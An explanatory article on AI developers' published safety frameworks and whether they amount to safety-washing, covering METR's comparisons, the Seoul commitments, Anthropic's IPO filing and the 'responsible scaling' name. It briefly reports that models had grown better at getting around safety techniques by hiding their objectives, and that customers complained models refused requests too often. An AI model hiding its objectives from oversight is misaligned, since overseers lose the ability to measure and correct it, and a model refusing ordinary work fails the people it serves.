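# Safety-washing and the reputational uses of AI companies' published safety frameworks

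## What are AI safety frameworks, and what does safety-washing mean?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will check them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and what it will do if it finds that ability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, most without any law requiring it.

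Safety-washing means presenting a company or product as safer, or more committed to safety, than the company's conduct warrants. Critics apply the term to some of these frameworks because they think the documents do more to improve a company's standing with customers, investors, recruits and the public than to reduce risk.

### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023 and has tracked them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve documents. The risks they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies add others. Google DeepMind covers large-scale manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, lists malware,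 child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly not catastrophic.

For each category of risk, a company usually sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model will need stronger safeguards. It then tests its models to see whether they have reached that level. A promise to apply a particular safeguard if a model reaches the threshold is called an if-then commitment.

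OpenAI's treatment of biological and chemical weapons, as METR quoted it in December 2025, is a fairly plain example. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice (someone with only a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to have suitable security controls in place while it develops the model. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, for instance, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

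Most of the safeguards either protect the model's weights or limit what users can get out of a released model. Companies protect the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model with no restrictions. Under many frameworks, the company will also hold back a release or halt development if its safeguards are not good enough.

The rest of a framework covers governance, meaning who decides, who checks, and how the company may change the document. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could come about, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the index's reviewers recommended removing leadership's power to overrule the group.

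METR's tally shows that the documents vary in what they cover. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing their models in a way that brings out their full abilities. The tally records whether an element appears, not how strong it is, and METR warns that indexing a framework does not mean endorsing its substance.

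### From one company to twelve

When METR made its first comparison, in August 2024, it had three policies to compare. Most of the growth since then followed a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" meaning the most capable general-purpose models). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

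The central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, has eight numbered undertakings. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and to make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, they agreed not to develop or deploy the model.

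That promise is strong on its face, but the surrounding text is looser. The commitments are voluntary, and the text repeatedly uses the words "as appropriate". A company may withhold sensitive commercial information, and its approach "may evolve" as long as it explains the change publicly. Signatories that do nothing face no penalty.

Four more companies joined just before the French summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI had signed, bringing the total to twenty. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-commissioned review of the evidence. In the following edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that a few jurisdictions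 had begun to turn parts of this voluntary practice into legal requirements.

Eight of the twenty signatories were not among those twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated running list, names six with no published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two had taken partial steps. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one that covers AI running on devices. The most recent check, by the Future of Life Institute, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and includes only two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Neither had published a framework, more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had none either, but they never signed.

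Companies also rewrite these documents often, so any account of their contents needs a date. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. The December 2025 comparison used version 2.2. Two months later, Anthropic released version 3.0, dropping its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally, and it has since made four smaller revisions.

### Where the word comes from

Greenwashing, an older term than safety-washing, describes companies misleading people about how environmentally friendly they are. The standard example is a hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, when doing so also reduces the hotel's laundry bill. Other industries have similar terms. "Humanewashing", for example, includes selling eggs from industrial sheds in cartons that show a rustic farm.

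Ethics-washing was the first variant to catch on in technology. Wagner (2018) used the term in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, while arguing that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) described how people had come to associate the word "ethics" with tech companies' self-regulation and with "shallow appearances of ethical behavior". In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) could assume that most people knew the expression.

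"Safety-washing" reached the AI safety community through Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong. As the field of AI alignment attracted money and attention, Scholl expected more people to present their projects as more helpful to it than they were, and he wanted a name that would make this habit easier to notice. His post opens with the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. He writes that Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about it. He took these figures from a single book hostile to the company and says he would not be stunned if they were misleading, though he confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. Scholl may not have been the first to use the term, since a commenter under the post recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles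 in 2018.

For Scholl, washing did not have to involve lying. He guessed that the towel notices do slightly more good than harm, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. But he thought cost drove the behaviour, and that hotels would probably worry less about water if it were cheaper. A company can therefore be washing even when its statements are true, its staff are sincere and its actions do a little good. The fault is that the company looks better overall than its conduct justifies.

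Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023) appeared half a year later, though Vaintrob had drafted it before coming across Scholl's post. It adds a list of tactics. A company might choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient. It might say "safety" but mean something else the public wants, such as a chatbot that avoids hateful remarks. It might set up a safety team and promote it in the press, but give it little power. Or it might promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy. The harms Vaintrob describes include confusion about what matters, people taking jobs at companies they would otherwise avoid, and a false sense of security. They also include a weaker incentive to improve, since a company that already has public approval for its label has less reason to spend money on actual safety.

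Both posts appeared before Anthropic published the first framework, so neither author had frameworks in mind. The closest item on Vaintrob's list is the safety team with good press and no power, and the complaint about frameworks is roughly the same, but about a document instead of a team. In a separate, technical use of the word, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) applies it to safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track a model's general capability, so that a company can present a model as safer when it is only more capable.

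### Three charges that critics run together

A typical accusation came in February 2025 from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that checked how far companies had kept their Seoul promises. Its press release quoted Jimmy Pham, who warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through". This combines two charges, that companies benefit from their promises and that they fail to keep them. Critics often add a third, that the promises were too weak to matter. Evidence for one of these charges is often not evidence for the others.

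To prove that a company published its safety framework to look good, a critic would need internal messages, board papers, testimony from people involved in the decision, or at least suggestive timing. Outsiders seldom have any of this evidence. Even proof of that motive wouldn't show that the framework is weak, because a framework written to impress customers can still be strict.

The charge that the text binds nobody is much easier to examine because the wording is public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the twelve documents and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do, or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute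 similarly wrote that the frameworks have "weak teeth".

Whether a company's conduct departs from its framework can be checked against records of when it tested and released a model, what it disclosed in the system card (the report on tests and risks published with a model), and what former employees say. Some departures are easy to establish, such as when a signatory promised a framework by February 2025 and had none in June 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies had done best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. This record is mixed, and most of the commitments predate the frameworks.

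The charge that a commitment is weakly worded can undercut the charge that the company broke it. If a company has promised only to take "appropriate" measures, almost nothing it does can count as a breach, so it can have a perfect compliance record under a weak framework. A critic can't consistently say that a clause commits the company to nothing and that the company has violated it. Breaches of precise commitments are easier to detect, so a documented breach may partly reflect the fact that the company promised something checkable.

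A related complaint fits under none of these headings. The Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. That may well be safety-washing, but it is not evidence that any of the three companies broke its framework, because statements made in interviews are not part of a framework.

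### Prominence and binding force

A document's prominence and binding force help to sort these cases. Prominence is how much a company publicizes a commitment in launch announcements, interviews, sales material and testimony to legislators. Binding force is how much the document limits the company's choices, through its wording, outside checks or law.

The size of an effort and the publicity it gets can vary independently. Chevron's preserve was tiny and, if Scholl's figures are right, its advertising was enormous, which made it a good example of greenwashing. How firmly a safety framework binds a company can depend on the choice of verb. OpenAI writes that it does "not deploy" models at the High threshold until it has reduced the risk. xAI's framework, as METR quoted it, sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". xAI relies more heavily on numbers than most of its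 peers, which looks rigorous, but a numerical threshold limits a company very little if the company can choose not to use it.

A safety framework should raise suspicion when it is prominent but only weakly binding. Prominence alone should not raise suspicion, since a company with a strict and costly policy would also have good reason to talk about it. A document written to satisfy a statute may bind a company tightly even if hardly anyone outside the company reads it.

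### The missing yardstick

A reader commenting on Vaintrob's post raised an objection that still has force. People can measure a company's carbon emissions or inspect how it treats its animals, then compare the results with its advertising. But the reader argued that nobody can objectively say a company is doing AI safety wrong, because nobody knows the correct approach. The reader, who thought existential risk from AI far-fetched but harm from present systems serious, feared that people would use the term "safety-washing" to attack anyone with a different view of what safety requires. Vaintrob largely agreed that this was a danger, but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is as settled as the reader implied.

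Later sources support the reader's view of the state of measurement. Ren and colleagues call the field "poorly defined and inconsistently measured". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, notes that officials sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with required safeguards, while AI developers write their own categories.

The objection is strong against any claim that a company's models are less safe than it pretends, when the critic has no accepted measure of how safe they are. It is much weaker against the charges about wording and conduct, because the critic can check whether the company's own document commits it to anything definite and whether the company then did it. Nobody needs a theory of AI safety to see that a promised framework never appeared. But a company writes its own framework and can keep the commitments vague. OpenAI's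 promise for the High threshold rests on safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. Without an agreed measure, an outsider can confirm that OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient but will find it much harder to show that the judgement was wrong.

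## What do companies gain from publishing a safety framework?

Most people who deal with an AI company cannot measure how safe its models are, so they rely on indirect signs. A bank choosing a supplier might look at the company's research, its test results, its executives' interviews and what it has refused to sell. A published framework is another sign, and it is easy to check for. But its effect on trust is hard to isolate. When customers, investors or recruits say they trust a company on safety, they are usually describing a general impression, and the framework may have contributed a great deal to it or nothing.

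Some of the gains have little to do with reputation. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the RSP in February, it listed what it had hoped the original would achieve, which did not include sales, fundraising or recruitment. It wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, other companies to adopt similar policies, and governments perhaps to turn those policies into law. It also expected that a model reaching a capability threshold would help convince the rest of the industry of the danger, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the hardest safeguards were required.

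Anthropic says the policy changed what its staff built. The RSP required more capable models to have a set of safeguards called ASL-3, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. To meet that standard, the company developed classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers, and it switched the safeguards on in May 2025. Anthropic also credits the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. The policy was less successful at building agreement about the risks, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments moved more slowly than the company had hoped.

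Anthropic is assessing its own work here, in a post that defends a looser policy. METR was also urging companies to write such documents, so Anthropic probably doesn't deserve all the credit for its rivals' frameworks. Its claim about the classifiers is more convincing, because the product did change. A rule setting out what a fast-growing staff must finish before a launch would be useful even if nobody outside the company read it.

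### Business customers

The web page on which Anthropic (2026) announced its plan to sell shares to the public ends with the slogan "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". The company makes a similar case to businesses. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a *Fortune* profile by Kahn (2025), has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that would appeal to businesses.

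The best evidence for this comes from Salesforce, a large seller of business software. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships team, said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than competing models. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had clashed with Amodei over Amodei's warnings about job losses, so the company had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. Still, Johnston was passing on what other people felt, and his account is about how the model behaved and doesn't involve the RSP.

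Anthropic's sales were growing. By December 2025 it claimed more than 300,000 business customers. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in summer 2025 put Anthropic's API revenue at $3.1 billion, slightly ahead of OpenAI's $2.9 billion. An API is the interface through which other businesses build products on a model.

Kahn attributes most of this success to performance, above all at writing code. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for one of its products because it was impressed by Claude's code. The drug maker Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to 15 minutes or less. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office tasks after finding that it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Safety plays no part in these three decisions as Kahn describes them. Kahn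 also thought customers might become less willing to pay Anthropic's higher prices as the gap between models narrowed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were already looking into cheaper models by June 2026.

"Safety" also means several things in these sales conversations. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's former head of sales, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely make things up. Others want a model that won't reveal company secrets or produce hate speech. The RSP is about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so a customer who picks Claude because it rarely makes things up is not rewarding Anthropic for its framework. Vaintrob's list of safety-washing tactics included saying "safety" while meaning something else that the public wants. A seller can drift into this without being dishonest,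 because some research both improves the product and reduces catastrophic risk. A model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to an insurer and may also be easier to control.

OpenAI and Google, the main rivals in Kahn's account, have frameworks too, so having one can't explain why a customer would choose Claude over ChatGPT or Gemini. A difference in strictness could, but only if buyers read the documents closely enough to notice it.

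The RSP may have helped sales indirectly, through the classifiers. Kahn reports that many business customers think Claude is harder to push past its guardrails than other models, and the classifiers are part of the reason. But strict safeguards also annoy customers. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about how often the models refused requests. Anthropic also at first required that it store business customers' data for safety monitoring, and later introduced a system meant to do the monitoring without storing the data.

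Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, along with some unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Whether or not the RSP required these measures, they show that a company's safeguards can lose it business even when it gains customers from its reputation for having them.

Purchasing departments could give safety frameworks a more direct effect on sales. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats the Future of Life Institute's grades as a guide to how well suppliers govern themselves. It advises buyers to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing where it exists, and an explanation of any material change to their safety commitments. If many buyers did this, a company that weakened its framework would have to explain the change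 to customers deciding whether to buy from it. However, the article gives no figures on how many buyers already ask such questions.

### Government buyers

In July 2025, almost two years after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year, $200 million contract to prototype AI for national security. The policy didn't prevent Anthropic from winning military work, but it isn't clear that it helped.

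The relationship broke down the following winter over Anthropic's limits on the use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree.

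Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. Anthropic won the first case and lost the second. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the court ruled the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights.

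On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the department had ample support for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law. The decision leaves in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

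Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth $100 million a year, or about 1 percent of the annual revenue it expected to be earning by the end of 2025. The larger danger was that other customers would be scared off. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protections. These were warnings about possible harm, not reports of lost sales. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the quarter before, so growth elsewhere more than made up for any losses.

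The dispute is better evidence about Anthropic's general reputation than about its framework, because the prohibitions were in its contract terms, not the RSP. Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP, without the old pause commitment, on 24 February, the same day that Hegseth met Amodei. Within one week, the company loosened its framework and refused to loosen its contract terms for a powerful customer, which is conflicting evidence about how firmly it keeps to its safety positions.

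### Investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. The State of AI, an online publication, points out that companies are legally liable for the statements they make in an S-1. Anthropic therefore has more reason to be careful in the S-1 than in an interview or a blog post.

Anthropic presents safety as part of the company's design on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance their financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. It calls this structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of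 the board.

The risk section presents safety mostly as something that could cost the company money. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) collects several of these passages. Anthropic warns that any safety controversy or incident, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage its business, even if the company is not at fault. A company known for safety probably has more to lose from such events than one that never emphasized it. Anthropic also warns that the regulation it campaigns for could slow its growth relative to competitors.

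Anthropic warns that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors", and could continue to do so. Safety frameworks are disclosures, as are the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes under its RSP. If the company is right, publishing them can bring closer scrutiny than a more secretive rival would face.

According to Nolan, Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The admission matters because frameworks depend on tests to show when a model needs stronger safeguards. Companies seldom make such admissions in launch announcements.

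Commentators disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever from a company going public, including a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared its length with other technology companies' filings and found 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

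The length proves little, because lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. A shareholder who was warned has a weaker case if things go wrong. Mowshowitz's point about what Anthropic is willing to give up is more revealing. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not unilaterally slow AI development, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI.

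If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's audiences want to hear different things. Someone worried about AI may join the company because they believe it would give up revenue for safety, while a shareholder may hope that it wouldn't. Firm promises suit the recruit and room for judgement suits the shareholder, so a company that needs both has a motive to write a framework that each can interpret in their own way. This inference from incentives doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else drafted a framework with that in mind.

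At least some analysts take the framework into account. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes said that Anthropic should have more to tell investors about dangerous AI behaviour than almost any other AI company, because safety is central to its brand. Rolfes mentioned Anthropic's RSP, risk reports and containment controls. Rolfes saw the danger as mainly operational, and said it could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation or lost trust among business customers. But Rolfes did not consider the documents sufficient, and advised investors to look in the S-1 for details of safety incidents, governance and testing.

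Anthropic's share price is unlikely to show how much the company gains from publishing a safety framework. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $183 billion in August 2025 and at $965 billion in a later funding round. Its annualised revenue also grew, from a projected $10 billion or so at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. That growth could account for most of the rise in valuation, and it would make it hard to detect any premium that investors paid for a safety reputation, let alone for the framework in particular.

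OpenAI has also taken the first steps towards selling shares. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported its preliminary filing in June 2026. Because the filing was confidential, outsiders could not see from it how OpenAI presents the Preparedness Framework to investors, or whether it regards its own disclosures as a liability.

### Recruits and staff

Anthropic describes itself on its website as "an AI safety and research company". Daniela Amodei, its president, told Kahn that the safety mission attracts a certain type of person. Kahn adds that the mission has made it easier to keep staff while Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. All seven of Anthropic's founders still worked at the company in December 2025.

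Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 two years later, so more than nine in ten had joined since about the time the first RSP appeared. But they also joined one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world, which was hiring large numbers of salespeople and support engineers as well as researchers. Staff who hold shares also have a financial reason to stay while the company's value is multiplying. Kahn's statement about retention is a reporter's judgement, and even retention figures that favoured Anthropic would not show how much the RSP contributed. OpenAI has a framework too, so merely having one does not explain why people choose Anthropic over OpenAI.

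Job boards for people who want to reduce AI risk have listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under the heading of AI safety, including posts in IT support and product engineering, and have repeated the companies' descriptions of themselves. Critics of this practice fear that idealistic applicants will assume any job at these companies makes AI safer. Vaintrob described a similar harm, in which people take jobs at companies they would otherwise avoid. Other people reply to these critics that employees worried about AI risk can influence their colleagues, see things outsiders can't, and raise the alarm if necessary.

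Jacob Coxon's case gives some support to both sides. The researcher joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, and resigned in September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that Coxon accused frontier AI companies of "gambling with our lives" on leaving, and that the resignation brought fears of AI catastrophe to a much wider audience. Anthropic's reputation had helped it recruit someone who then used what they had learned to criticise the whole industry.

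Coxon described Anthropic's safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving, so his resignation isn't proof of safety-washing. A framework could fail in this way, with staff who believe in it and a company under too much competitive pressure to follow it. Amodei publicly backed Coxon. Lansing thinks Amodei had little choice, because Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 and could hardly deny in public the dangers it was describing to regulators. That is speculation about Amodei's motives, and he may simply have agreed with Coxon.

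### Lawmakers and the public

The clearest benefit of publishing a framework may be influence over legislation. Anthropic points out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice now call for developers of the most advanced models to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, which is what it had hoped the RSP would lead to. A company that already has a framework has done part of the work of complying and has shown legislators a version of the requirement that it would accept.

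Critics see self-interest in Anthropic's positions on AI regulation. Lansing notes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. In 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was playing up threats to win support for rules it was best placed to meet. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. According to Lansing's summary, the bill would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

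In its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that the rules it supports would also apply to it and could limit its products or delay its models, which suggests that holding back rivals is not its only aim. But it also complains that regulators pay closer attention to companies that disclose more. A law that made every developer publish a framework would remove that disadvantage, so mandatory disclosure could help a company that lobbied for it even if it is also good policy.

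A reputation for safety has also antagonised some government officials. Kahn found that important members of the Trump administration ranged from sceptical to hostile, and that White House officials were displeased when Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for technology leaders in September 2025. Lansing reports that a year later he attended Trump's summit for AI executives and dined privately with the president, even though the Pentagon dispute was still in the courts. Other factors evidently also affect how much a safety reputation harms a company politically.

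Lansing argues that talking loudly about the risks is good publicity for Anthropic with the wider public because it makes the company seem trustworthy to suspicious people. The State of AI similarly calls existential risk "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" over the past five years, since doing so set the company apart from its competitors. Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on the writers' sense of how people react rather than on data about public trust. Repeated warnings of catastrophe could also put people off the company, or off AI altogether.

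People might trust Anthropic more than OpenAI because of its warnings, its quarrel with the Pentagon, or a chatbot they like, so a poll that found this difference would not show how much frameworks contribute. A better test would give similar groups of people descriptions of the same company that vary in whether it has published a framework and how strict the framework is. If mentioning a framework raised trust but making it stricter did not raise trust further, a company could gain as much from a weak framework as from a strong one.

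## What do names such as "responsible scaling" suggest, and are they accurate?

People who never read a safety framework may still see or hear its title in a headline or a minister's speech. The most disputed title is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" here means building more capable AI systems, so someone who knew only the title would infer that the company will keep doing this and will do it responsibly.

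### Where the phrase came from

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which presented such policies as something any developer could adopt. It defines an RSP as a statement of how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

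The phrase was already in use. METR linked to discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, UK technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic. It also thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language", so some thought had gone into the wording.

In AI, "scaling" normally means training larger models with more data and computing power. METR uses the word more broadly in a footnote, to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). METR hoped that responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. The name seems a poor fit for supporters of a moratorium, who don't want scaling of any kind.

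The UK government soon had its own variant, "responsible capability scaling". This was the heading for one of nine areas in which it asked leading companies to describe their policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers first sent in a letter dated 5 October, so the heading existed within weeks of the first RSP. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, described responsible capability scaling in much the same terms as METR, including readiness to pause if safeguards were missing. The government called the paper a "potential menu" and did not tell companies to adopt anything on it.

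### Does the name prejudge the answer?

Two days before the UK paper appeared, Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards, criticized the name in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023), posted under the username simeon_c. Campos objected that the name implies the decision to scale is already settled, when one way to reduce the risk would be to stop. The name also implies that a company can safely build a more capable model, although the tests under the policy are supposed to determine whether it can.

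Campos thought "catastrophic scaling" might be more apt if nobody could rule out a 1 percent chance of extinction. Some forecasters and researchers Campos asked put the annual risk from a model at Anthropic's ASL-3 level above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. Campos does not say how many people answered or how they reached their numbers, so these estimates are weak evidence. But the objection to the word "responsible" depends only on the weaker claim that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be acceptably low.

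Campos proposed the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments", or any other name that did not presuppose the outcome of the safety test and made clear that the policy was neither sufficient nor a good basis for regulation. The suggested name makes it clearer that companies impose the rules on themselves. But "safety commitments" can also be inaccurate, since some frameworks commit companies to very little. "Voluntary" is also out of date, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

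The main defence of RSPs came before this attack. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023, posting as evhub) argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that an RSP can state that condition. The company stops when a model reaches a given capability level and resumes once it meets specified safety and security targets. On this account, an RSP is a conditional pause, whatever its name suggests. Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP.

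METR's definition supports Hubinger, and so does the UK paper. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea's design, makes the more cautious claim that policies like Anthropic's raise the probability of a pause if a company can't put protections in place quickly enough. But the name can still mislead, even if the policy allows for a pause. A bank's "responsible lending" policy may tell its staff to refuse a loan, but the phrase doesn't suggest that the bank might stop lending altogether.

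In early 2025, the title of Hubinger's own post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, drew a similar objection. A commenter argued that the title was wrong about voluntary RSPs, since companies seemed unlikely to pause on their own for as long as safety required, but that it might be roughly right about RSPs that governments enforced. Hubinger replied that the post already described regulation as the next step after voluntary policies. The commenter agreed, but still thought the title implied a conclusion that wasn't quite right.

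METR's original page describes a case in which the name would be plainly false, because a company could follow its Responsible Scaling Policy while admitting that its scaling was unsafe. The page suggested that a developer might include an escape clause allowing it to keep scaling if its rivals posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. A developer that used the clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that "their scaling is no longer safe". Campos attacked this clause too, but noted that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

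METR edited its page on 26 October 2023, the day after Campos's post, because readers worried that it seemed to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation. The page now states that they are not one. The edit partly provided the disclaimer that Campos wanted, but it did not change the name.

In 2023, the name "responsible scaling" left out the most important thing about Anthropic's policy, which was that it might require the company to stop. The name has become harder to defend since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Version 3.1 of the policy clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which any company can do without a policy.

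### What other companies call their frameworks

Of the twelve titles that METR listed in December 2025, seven contained "frontier", four contained "safety" and only Anthropic's contained "scaling". METR now calls the whole group "frontier AI safety policies". None of the titles mentions a regulator, an auditor or anyone else outside the company, so each suggests that the company decides.

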